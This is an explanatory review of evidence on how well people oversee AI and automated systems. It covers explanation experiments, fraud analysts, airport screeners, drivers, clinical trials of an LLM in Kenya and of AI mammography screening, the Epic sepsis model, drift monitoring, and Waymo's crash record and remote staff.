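Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 students on models that predicted whether film reviews were positive and whether people earned more than $50,000. The students studied 16 examples, guessed the model's output on new cases, studied the same examples again with explanations, and guessed again. The test cases included a balance of correct and incorrect model outputs, so students could not do well just by working out the right answer.

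Without explanations, the students guessed correctly 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes. LIME raised accuracy for incomes by 11 percentage points (interval 2 to 20). Explanations that pointed to a similar known example raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 10 points (interval 1 to 18). The other 18 comparisons showed no significant effect. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped in the counterfactual test.

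*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) gave participants more help by letting them change the examples and watch how the output and the explanation changed. They still did only slightly better than guessing, with or without explanations, even when the model was linear. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found in experiments with 3,800 people that participants could predict a model better if it had few inputs and they could see how it worked. But these participants were no better at following the model when it was right. Seeing how it worked even made them worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

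A newer experiment, *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), had better results. It tested 335 people on models with five inputs, and those who saw feature attributions alongside the test case predicted the output better than those who never saw explanations. However, attributions from SHAP or LIME nearly reveal the output. Participants in an earlier round of interviews added up the bars for each side, and Hase and Bansal had separated the explained cases from the test cases to prevent this. The more useful finding is that people who had practised with explanations also tended to do better on cases without them, although the advantage varied in size between datasets.

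For LLMs, the explanation is usually the model's own text. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. With GPT-4's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be due to chance. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the new question, but could otherwise mislead. One participant read that delivering mail was less dangerous than certain other jobs and took this as a sign of how GPT-4 would judge police work.

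Hong and Roth also had LLMs make the predictions. Explanations raised a weaker LLM's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15, much larger gains than people got. The LLM's predictions matched the volunteers' about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Researchers increasingly use LLMs in place of people because human studies are hard to run at scale, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that an LLM can make its predictions without using the explanation.

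Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, object that people at work rarely have to guess a model's output, because they can see it. They cite an experiment in which success at this kind of guessing, called forward prediction, did not carry over to a real decision. This is a fair objection to using forward prediction to measure usefulness, but an overseer still has to anticipate where the model will be wrong, which is harder than predicting its output.

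### Feeling able to predict

In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a questionnaire to measure how predictable a system seems to its users. They started with 60 statements and kept six, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." People rate each statement from 1 to 7, and the score is the average. Some statements are about whether people have seen enough of the system's behaviour, and others are about whether that behaviour is consistent. More practice can make up for having seen too few examples, but it cannot make a random system predictable.

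They then showed 200 people how a simple model had labelled 20 restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The model added up scores for individual words, so it scored phrases such as "wasn't good" incorrectly. Participants guessed its output on new sentences and filled in the questionnaire. The correlation between how well they felt they could predict the model and how well they actually did was 0.05, or practically zero.

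Different factors affected how predictable people found the model and how accurately they predicted it. People found the model more predictable when important words were highlighted in the text than when a bar chart showed the same information, but their predictions were no more accurate. Adding random noise to the word scores made their predictions much less accurate, but they found the model just as predictable. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people relied on their own reading of each sentence and mistook this for knowledge of the model.

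After adjusting for trust and other factors, people with higher questionnaire scores predicted the system's behaviour somewhat better, while people who trusted the system more predicted it worse. The relationship between scores and predictions is too weak for the questionnaire to replace a test of prediction. A bank that asks its staff whether they understand a model should also ask them to predict what it will do.

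### Two experiments with fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) and a later study by Amarasinghe and colleagues tested the same three professional analysts on payments to the same online retailer. The retailer's model scores each payment for risk. In the later study's data, software approved 82.1% of payments and rejected 3.2%, and analysts reviewed the uncertain ones in between.

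In both experiments, the analysts first saw only the payment details, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation of the score. The explanation listed the six inputs that most affected the score, according to SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Time, 2022 |
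|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62.0% | 60 s | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 45 s | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 46 s | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50 s | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 s | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| With random inputs | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
| With irrelevant inputs | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 s |

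In 2021 the score seemed to worsen the analysts' performance. The explanations seemed to reverse much of that decline, but the improvement was not statistically significant. In 2022 the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, and the explanations only slowed them down.

The fraud rate may explain part of the difference, but not all of it. Jesus and colleagues chose payments so that half were fraudulent, while Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the real rate of 15%. Analysts who expect little fraud will approve most payments, so they will miss a lot when half are fraudulent. But at a 15% fraud rate, analysts who caught the same share of fraud and blocked the same share of good payments as in 2021 would have been about 77% accurate with the details, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations, so the score would still have looked harmful. Some of the drop may have been chance,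 because that stage of the first experiment used only 200 payments, compared with 500 per condition in the second experiment.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of this job. With a fraud rate of 15%, an analyst who approved every payment would be 85% accurate, better than the real analysts in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore weighted each mistake by its cost to the retailer:

$$\text{revenue lost} = \frac{3 \times \text{fraud approved} + 0.8 \times \text{good payments declined}}{4 \times \text{all good payments}}$$

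All quantities are in dollars. The 4 is the sum of a good sale's value (1) and the value of the customer's future business (3). Declining a good payment costs 0.8 because the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future business (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). If all payments were the same size, approving everything would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, so the analysts were worth employing. The score raised their accuracy mainly by leading them to decline fewer good payments, which is the cheaper mistake, so it saved little money.

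The random and irrelevant explanations served as placebos. An irrelevant one might cite the last two digits of an internet address. If real explanations helped because of their content, they should have helped more than the placebos, but they did not. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that almost any explanation makes users more satisfied. The fraud analysts, however, gave the irrelevant explanations low ratings, though their decisions were about as good with these as with the real ones.

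The analysts felt sure of 24% of their decisions when they saw only the score, and of 27% to 36% when they also saw real explanations. They did not pass significantly fewer cases to senior colleagues with explanations, which would have been a more practical sign of confidence.

The second experiment had only three analysts, and they always saw the explanations last, so practice or boredom could have affected the results. The researchers also settled the cost weights after the experiment, partly by consulting the analysts. It is still better evidence about the job than the first experiment, and it gives the retailer no reason to pay for these explanations. The analysts asked for other information, such as whether the highlighted facts were accurate and how the company had decided similar cases before.

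### Baggage screeners and crime analysts

The simplest way to explain an alarm in airport baggage screening is to put a frame around the suspicious area. The frame shows the screener where to look, but it may also draw attention away from the rest of the bag.

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested this with professional screeners and analysed the results from 99 of them. Each screener examined 534 X-ray images of cabin bags for bombs, guns and knives. A simulated detector put a red frame around possible explosives. It found 75% of the bombs and raised false alarms on 7% of the bags without bombs. The false alarms were all on harmless bags for one group, and all on bags with a gun or knife outside the frame for another. A third group got both kinds.

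Screeners missed more knives when the frame pointed to the wrong place, even though they had practised on 66 bags with feedback and the researchers had warned them that the frame could be wrong. In an earlier experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, students missed most of the knives when the frame was in the wrong place.

Huegli and colleagues suggest clearer instructions, or sending every bag with an alarm straight to a second check, where staff open it or test it for traces of explosives. Screeners then could not dismiss a correct alarm, but many harmless bags would also go to the second check. Current detectors raise false alarms on 6% to 20% of bags, so an airport with 10,000 bags a day would have to check between 600 and 2,000 of them unnecessarily.

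How much an alarm helps depends on how good the detector is and how good the screener would be without it, as CASRA (2021), a Swiss research centre for airport security, points out. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, measured this in a simulated subway checkpoint with 18 students. Researchers in this field often combine detections and false alarms in one number:

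$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

*H* is the share of dangerous bags detected, *F* is the share of safe bags that raise an alarm, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A detector that catches 90% of dangerous bags and raises an alarm on 10% of safe ones scores 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56, and one that guesses at random scores 0.

When the detector gave simple "Danger" or "Safe" messages, people improved on its results more if it was less reliable. Students scored about 70% higher than the detector alone when it was 70% reliable, but only 11% higher when it was 90% reliable. Only six students worked at each level of reliability, and 30% of the bags contained a forbidden item, far more than at a real checkpoint.

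Police analysts who look for crimes by the same offender have more time than screeners. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) used eye-tracking to study how they read an AI tool's suggestions and the features behind them. The analysts often checked the suggestions against their usual table of offenders' behaviour. This takes longer, but it gives them evidence from outside the model, which an explanation of the model cannot provide.

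### Drivers and air traffic controllers

Drivers who have to take over from an automated car have very little time to read an explanation. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found that drivers took back control in about 2.7 seconds on average. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 81 metres in that time. Drivers took longer when holding a device such as a phone, and less time when the situation was urgent.

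Drivers may respond quickly to a warning but still respond badly. In a 2013 simulator experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those given five seconds reacted sooner but generally drove worse.

Jeamin Koo and colleagues tested spoken explanations in 2015, using a simulated car that braked by itself. Some of the 64 drivers heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both and some heard neither. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better and liked the message most. Hearing both led to the safest driving but also more negative feelings. The reason was useful here because it was a fact about the road, which drivers could see for themselves, rather than an account of how the software had reached its decision.

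Air traffic controllers have more time, but they also have firm habits. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst recorded how controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft, and later showed them the same solutions presented as a computer's advice. The controllers accepted advice that matched their own solutions more often, and faster, than advice that did not. They still rejected their own solutions about a quarter of the time. The experiment tested agreement, not safety, but it suggests that explaining a sound solution may not be enough to get a controller to accept it. A controller may understand the solution and still reject it just because it came from a machine or because several solutions would work.

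People also judge some errors more harshly than others. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) examines reactions to errors by software that marks people near the track. It compares plausible misses with implausible ones and with false alarms, such as marking a safety vest or a poster. Two systems with the same miss rate may therefore not seem equally reliable to an overseer.

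### Overseers and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. Some got advice from a system that discriminated by gender, and others from one programmed to be fair.

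The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, but the participants' own prejudices still affected them. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. The interviews also showed that they needed guidance on when to override the advice.

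Even an overseer who cares about fairness would have trouble noticing this kind of bias when reviewing one case at a time. Suppose a system recommends 50% of men and 40% of equally qualified women. An ordinary statistical test would need nearly 400 applications from each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A loan officer may never see that many at once, but the bank's head office could check them in an afternoon.

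### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that people cannot do what most of these policies expect of them. People follow bad advice, override good advice, and do not reliably correct errors or bias.

Green thinks the rules can do harm as well as fail. A government agency can adopt a flawed or controversial system, promise that a person will have the final say, and avoid the question of whether it should use the system at all. If something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame the person overseeing the system. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would have to be able to review and reject the plan before the system goes into use.

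Some writers accept the evidence but think oversight can be improved. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer can be effective with enough power to intervene, enough knowledge of the system and the situation, enough self-control, and the right intentions. The professionals in the Commission's experiment had the power to intervene but apparently lacked some of the other qualities. Johann Laux (2023) proposes building distrust into the institutions around the overseer, for instance through collective decisions and ways to hold overseers to account.

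Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. A refused borrower can argue with a loan officer, and the officer may know something not in the database. Green's proposal allows this, since an agency could still assign a person to hear appeals. His argument is strongest against legally required oversight that nobody has tested, and it applies less to a trained screener whose detection rate the airport measures.

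### Making people decide first

In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos ran an experiment with 199 people in which some had to decide before seeing a system's advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These measures reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but did not eliminate it. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited more. Participants liked the most effective versions least.

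People who decide before seeing AI advice can still change a right answer to a wrong one. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied this in an experiment with 200 people who classified prices with AI advice. They report that using explanations to make the system more transparent directly reduced these harmful changes. But it also led people to trust the system more and to hold it responsible for the decision, and both of these went with more harmful changes. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the trust or the sense of responsibility, so the harmful effect through trust and responsibility is less certain.

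Deciding first is impossible for a driver with three seconds to act. It suits loan officers better, but it would remove much of the time saving that leads lenders to use AI.

### Showing where the system is weak

Ángel Alexander Cabrera and colleagues (2023) told people in plain words which kinds of cases an AI system tended to get wrong. In experiments where 225 people identified fake reviews and classified satellite images and birds, these descriptions could improve accuracy, partly because people recognised the system's failures. The method depends on testing the system thoroughly enough to find its weaknesses first.

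A system can also show its uncertainty as it works. Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated automated car in snow, and showed some of them a continuous display of how well the car could cope. These drivers trusted the car less and looked away from the road more than the others, yet they took over faster when they had to. The display apparently showed them when they could safely look away.

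In Zhou's subway experiment, students used simple alarms and a version with two extra messages, "Warning" and "Possible safe", for cases where the detector was less sure. With the 90% reliable detector, they scored 1.87 using the graded messages, while the detector alone scored 2.56. That is roughly equivalent to detecting 83% of dangerous items with 17% false alarms, instead of 90% and 10%. The extra messages took no information away, since students could have treated "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe". Perhaps the messages encouraged students to second-guess a detector that was usually right. At the lower levels of reliability, the two kinds of alarm did not differ significantly. Each group had only six students, so the result needs repeating before it is used to redesign checkpoints.

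### Passing uncertain cases to a person

The online retailer already sent analysts only the payments its model was unsure about. This saves a great deal of work but leaves people with the hardest cases. The analysts caught only about half of the fraud in these payments, whether or not they saw the model's score. The score is also least informative for these payments because they all have similar scores, so explaining it is unlikely to help much.

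The arrangement also prevents people from catching the model's confident mistakes. If the model gives a fraudulent payment a very low score, the software approves it and no analyst sees it. A company can check for such mistakes by sending analysts a small random sample of low-scoring payments.

### Showing prediction sets

In a randomised trial, Jesse Cresswell and colleagues (2024) found that people were more accurate with prediction sets than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer just as often. Dongping Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared prediction sets with simpler displays for labelling images. The sets were no better than the simpler displays on easy images, and sometimes worse, but they helped with images unlike those the model had learnt from, especially when the sets were short.

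Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez tested a stricter version with 2,751 people, who had to choose an answer from the set. They did better than people who were free to choose any answer, presumably because many of the answers chosen from outside the set were wrong. But people restricted to the set cannot correct the system when the right answer is missing from it. A hospital or bank that adopted this version would give up some human oversight for better average accuracy.

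## Trials and monitoring of systems in real use

An AI tool that works well in the laboratory can be useless in practice, and occasionally one that did poorly in the laboratory helps. A radiologist in an experiment knows that no patient's treatment depends on the answer, while the same radiologist at work has a queue of patients, fixed habits and perhaps a colleague to ask. Over months of use, staff also get used to the tool, and the patients, scanners and software change.

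Field studies rarely isolate the effect of an explanation, because most of them test the whole tool. Two large recent trials did this, one of an LLM in Kenya and one of AI-supported breast screening in Sweden. Trials in real use that randomly assign which staff see an explanation seem to be very rare in these four fields, if any exist.

One obstacle to testing explanations in real use is the number of patients needed. Suppose treatment fails for 2% of patients when clinicians get AI advice alone, and adding explanations lowers that to 1.9%. A trial would need about 300,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could be much smaller if it measured how often clinicians reject wrong advice. But laboratory studies measure this by planting wrong advice, which researchers can hardly do with real patients.

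### An LLM in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o without the patient's name. It then shows a green, yellow or red signal and written suggestions, which the officer can ignore.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 52 clinical officers access to the system and left 51 without it. The officers saw 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to a hospital, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Family doctors judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

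Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. But after adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%. The interval around that estimate ran from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the tool may have made no difference.

The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the two groups worked in different places. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. Imagine a tool that reduces failures by a fifth everywhere, from 1% to 0.8% at an easy clinic and from 3% to 2.4% at a hard one. If officers with the tool see 80% of their patients at the hard clinic, and the others see 80% of theirs at the easy one, the totals are

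$$0.2 \times 0.8\% + 0.8 \times 2.4\% \approx 2.1\% \qquad\qquad 0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 3\% = 1.4\%$$

The tool then looks harmful even though it helped at both clinics. In the actual trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but each estimate was very uncertain.

The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that the tool would halve the failure rate, which was ambitious because many patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions. This trial also could not rule out rare harms.

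The tool did better on the quality of care that officers recorded. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis appropriate (odds 74% higher) and the treatment plan appropriate (71% higher). In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, senior author Bilal Mateen calls the combined findings "reassuring but also sobering". The better ratings call for some caution because the reviewers were judging officers' notes, and officers could copy the LLM's text into them. The researchers found no clear improvement in the particular actions they looked at, such as giving antibiotics correctly or starting treatment for high blood pressure.

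The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the LLM's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel thought their response unjustified in 71.6%. Ignoring good advice seems to have been a more common problem in these clinics than following bad advice, which is what laboratory researchers mostly worry about. A clearer explanation might have persuaded the officers, but they might also have been too busy to read it.

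A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect: "That child would have just gone home." Her account may well be right, and a trial that counts failures over two weeks could easily miss such a benefit. But a single success cannot show how often the tool helps or misleads.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an opaque AI system could decide which mammograms need both. The system scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading.

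Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the final results in the Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing, either before the next screening or within two years. Some are cancers that the radiologists missed.

| | With AI | Double reading |
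|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of these cancers that screening found, so with AI it is 338 ÷ (338 + 82). Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

AusDoc's headline overstates the result. The 12% reduction amounts to 11 cancers, and the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that the AI arrangement was not appreciably worse than double reading, and it did. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which is a good reason to use the arrangement even if it is no better than double reading.

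The higher sensitivity is harder to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the other 65 would otherwise have been found at a later screening or never. Detecting either kind raises sensitivity, but finding the first kind early may save lives, while finding the second leads to unnecessary treatment. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports 16% fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group, which is encouraging, but only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

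The MASAI trial is close to the thorough validation that Ghassemi and colleagues recommended over explanations of individual decisions. It showed that the screening arrangement worked without anyone having to know why the system gave a mammogram a score of 10. However, the evidence is for the whole arrangement, including Swedish radiologists and one version of one company's software, so a clinic that used the same scores to skip the radiologist entirely could not rely on it.

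### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals sometimes adopt systems before they have this kind of evidence. The medical record software sold by Epic, an American company, included a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it on 38,455 hospital stays.

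The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis, two-thirds of all cases. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics.

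A 2024 study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues at the same university suggested a reason. The model looked accurate when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, with an AUC of about 0.87, but this fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the model did about as well as guessing. It had apparently learnt to recognise signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, much as the skin cancer model responded to surgeons' ink.

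An inaccurate model can still be useful if staff respond well to it. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues randomised 598 emergency patients at a Cleveland hospital and showed doctors and pharmacists the Epic model's alerts for about half of them. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with alerts and 3.0 without, and patients in the alert group spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital. The pharmacists may have contributed more than the model did, but testing this would have required a third group in which a simpler rule prompted the pharmacists.

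Epic released a second version in 2022. According to the news site STAT, it depends less on doctors' antibiotic orders, and Epic recommends that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. This addresses the main criticisms, but it also gives each hospital a slightly different model. A hospital therefore can't judge how well its own copy works from the Michigan results or from another hospital's results for the new version.

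### Monitoring for distribution shift

Hospitals need to keep testing a model after their initial tests. In spring 2020, as COVID-19 spread, sepsis alerts from the Epic model rose by 43% across 24 American hospitals while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled (1.43 ÷ 0.65 = 2.2). The model had learnt from patients whose fevers often meant bacterial infection, but many patients now had a virus. The University of Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off that April.

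Staff noticed this shift without any statistics. A hospital can catch smaller shifts by tracking how often the model raises an alert. Suppose the model normally flags 36 of 400 inpatients a day (9%). If patients are independent of each other and nothing has changed, the daily number will almost always fall between about 19 and 53, so the hospital should investigate a day with 80 alerts.

Banks do something similar with credit scores. They divide the scores into bands and calculate a population stability index:

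$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here *e_i* is the share of applicants in band *i* when the bank built the model, and *a_i* is the share now. If the low, middle and high bands held 20%, 50% and 30% of applicants then and hold 35%, 50% and 15% now, the index is 0.19. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is unimportant, one between 0.1 and 0.25 deserves a closer look, and a higher one means the bank should consider rebuilding the model.

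Neither check measures whether the model's predictions are still accurate. The index would jump if the bank advertised to students, even if the model scored students well. It would stay at zero if the same kinds of people applied but a recession made them all more likely to default. A bank has to compare predictions with outcomes to detect that change. Banks usually learn of fraud within weeks, when customers dispute payments, but defaults can take years, so lenders watch for early signs such as a missed first payment.

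Hospitals learn outcomes sooner but often have too few of them to detect a decline in performance quickly. If the share of sepsis cases a model detects falls from 60% to 50%, a hospital needs about 190 sepsis cases to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop. At 50 cases a month, that takes almost four months.

A successful model can also appear to get worse. Suppose 100 of 800 alerts are correct, and doctors respond by treating 40 of those patients so early that they never meet the criteria for sepsis. The records will then show only 60 correct alerts, and the share of correct alerts will fall from 12.5% to 7.5%. A model retrained on these records will learn that such patients are safe, as the pneumonia models did with asthma. One remedy is to withhold alerts for a random sample of patients, but this is hard to justify once staff believe that the alerts save lives.

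### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the largest body of field evidence on any driverless system. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whereas human drivers would have had 3.77 in the same places. That is 82% fewer injury crashes, a difference of 841.

#### How Waymo estimates the human rate

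The human figure is an estimate. Waymo's researchers start with police records of crashed passenger vehicles and official mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways. They then make two adjustments, which amount roughly to

$$\text{human rate} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.32} \sum_j w_j \, r_j$$

where *r_j* is the police-reported rate of injury crashes in area *j* and *w_j* is the share of Waymo's miles driven there. The fraction corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, since Waymo has to report all of its own.

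The weights matter because crashes are more common in dense areas. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi company does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair comparison is the human average with the same 70% weight, which is 4.8. If the company has 2 crashes per million miles, its rate is 29% lower than 2.8 and 58% lower than 4.8.

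#### Possible biases

The reporting correction is a national estimate, and the true share may differ between cities. But even without the correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo does not adjust for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. If its cars do more of their driving at night than other cars do, the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are there to get hurt. Waymo reasonably replies that its cars' airbags inflate even when no one is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are also down by 82%.

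The average human driver may be too low a standard for self-driving cars, and older cars may make the human record worse. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap. Waymo's advantage over sober, attentive drivers would probably be smaller, but nobody has good data on how many miles they drive.

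Outside researchers have reached similar conclusions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found 81% fewer injury crashes, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would report to the police. The 68% depends on the researchers' judgement, from reading the reports, of which crashes a person would have reported. They counted 64 for Waymo. If they had counted 100, the reduction would have been 50%. The results also varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there was little data.

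We can learn little about other companies from the comparison, because Waymo voluntarily reports its mileage and its competitors do not, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. An earlier study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), used San Francisco's Uber drivers as one of its benchmarks. It found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers, while Cruise, then a competitor, crashed significantly more often. The IIHS comparison also does not cover freeways. Sinkewicz reported that California barred Waymo's cars from them in November 2026.

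Waymo also combines data from every software version since the service began, so years of good results could mask a recent deterioration. The reduction has been steady so far, however. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that it was 80% in an analysis of the first 7.1 million miles.

#### Which crashes remain

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
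| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Rear-end collisions now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, counting all crashes regardless of fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 recent crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When Waymo's cars were at fault, they had nearly always been too cautious, as when one stopped on a freeway. This pattern helps other drivers and regulators predict the cars' mistakes.

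#### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for the result to be statistically meaningful. Their mileage is close to the 275 million miles they would have to drive without a death to show that they match the national average, but they have already been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. A count of deaths per mile includes such a crash even though the Waymo was not at fault.

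The closest available measure counts crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo's cars had about 3, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers, a reduction of 95%. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Cars that avoid so many serious injuries very likely prevent deaths too, but the two may not fall by the same proportion.

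### The role of remote staff

Waymo's cars can request help from a person in unusual situations. In February 2026, about 70 people were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They answer the cars' questions, and the software can reject their advice. They do not steer the cars or watch them continuously. The crash record therefore reflects the cars and these people together, just as the Kenyan trial measured an LLM together with the clinical officers who used it.

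It is unknown how much the cars' record depends on the remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Markey asked seven companies how often their cars need help, and all seven refused to say. Waymo has 70 people on duty around the clock for 3,000 cars, but this does not prove that requests for help are rare. Those 70 people provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars drive about four million miles in that time. If each request took a minute, the staff could handle one for every six miles driven. The actual rate is probably much lower, since a service like this needs spare capacity.

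Delay is unlikely to matter for most questions. A message takes about 0.15 seconds to travel between a car and the American centres and 0.25 seconds between a car and the centres abroad, and the car has often already stopped when it sends the question. Wrong answers are a bigger concern. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents.

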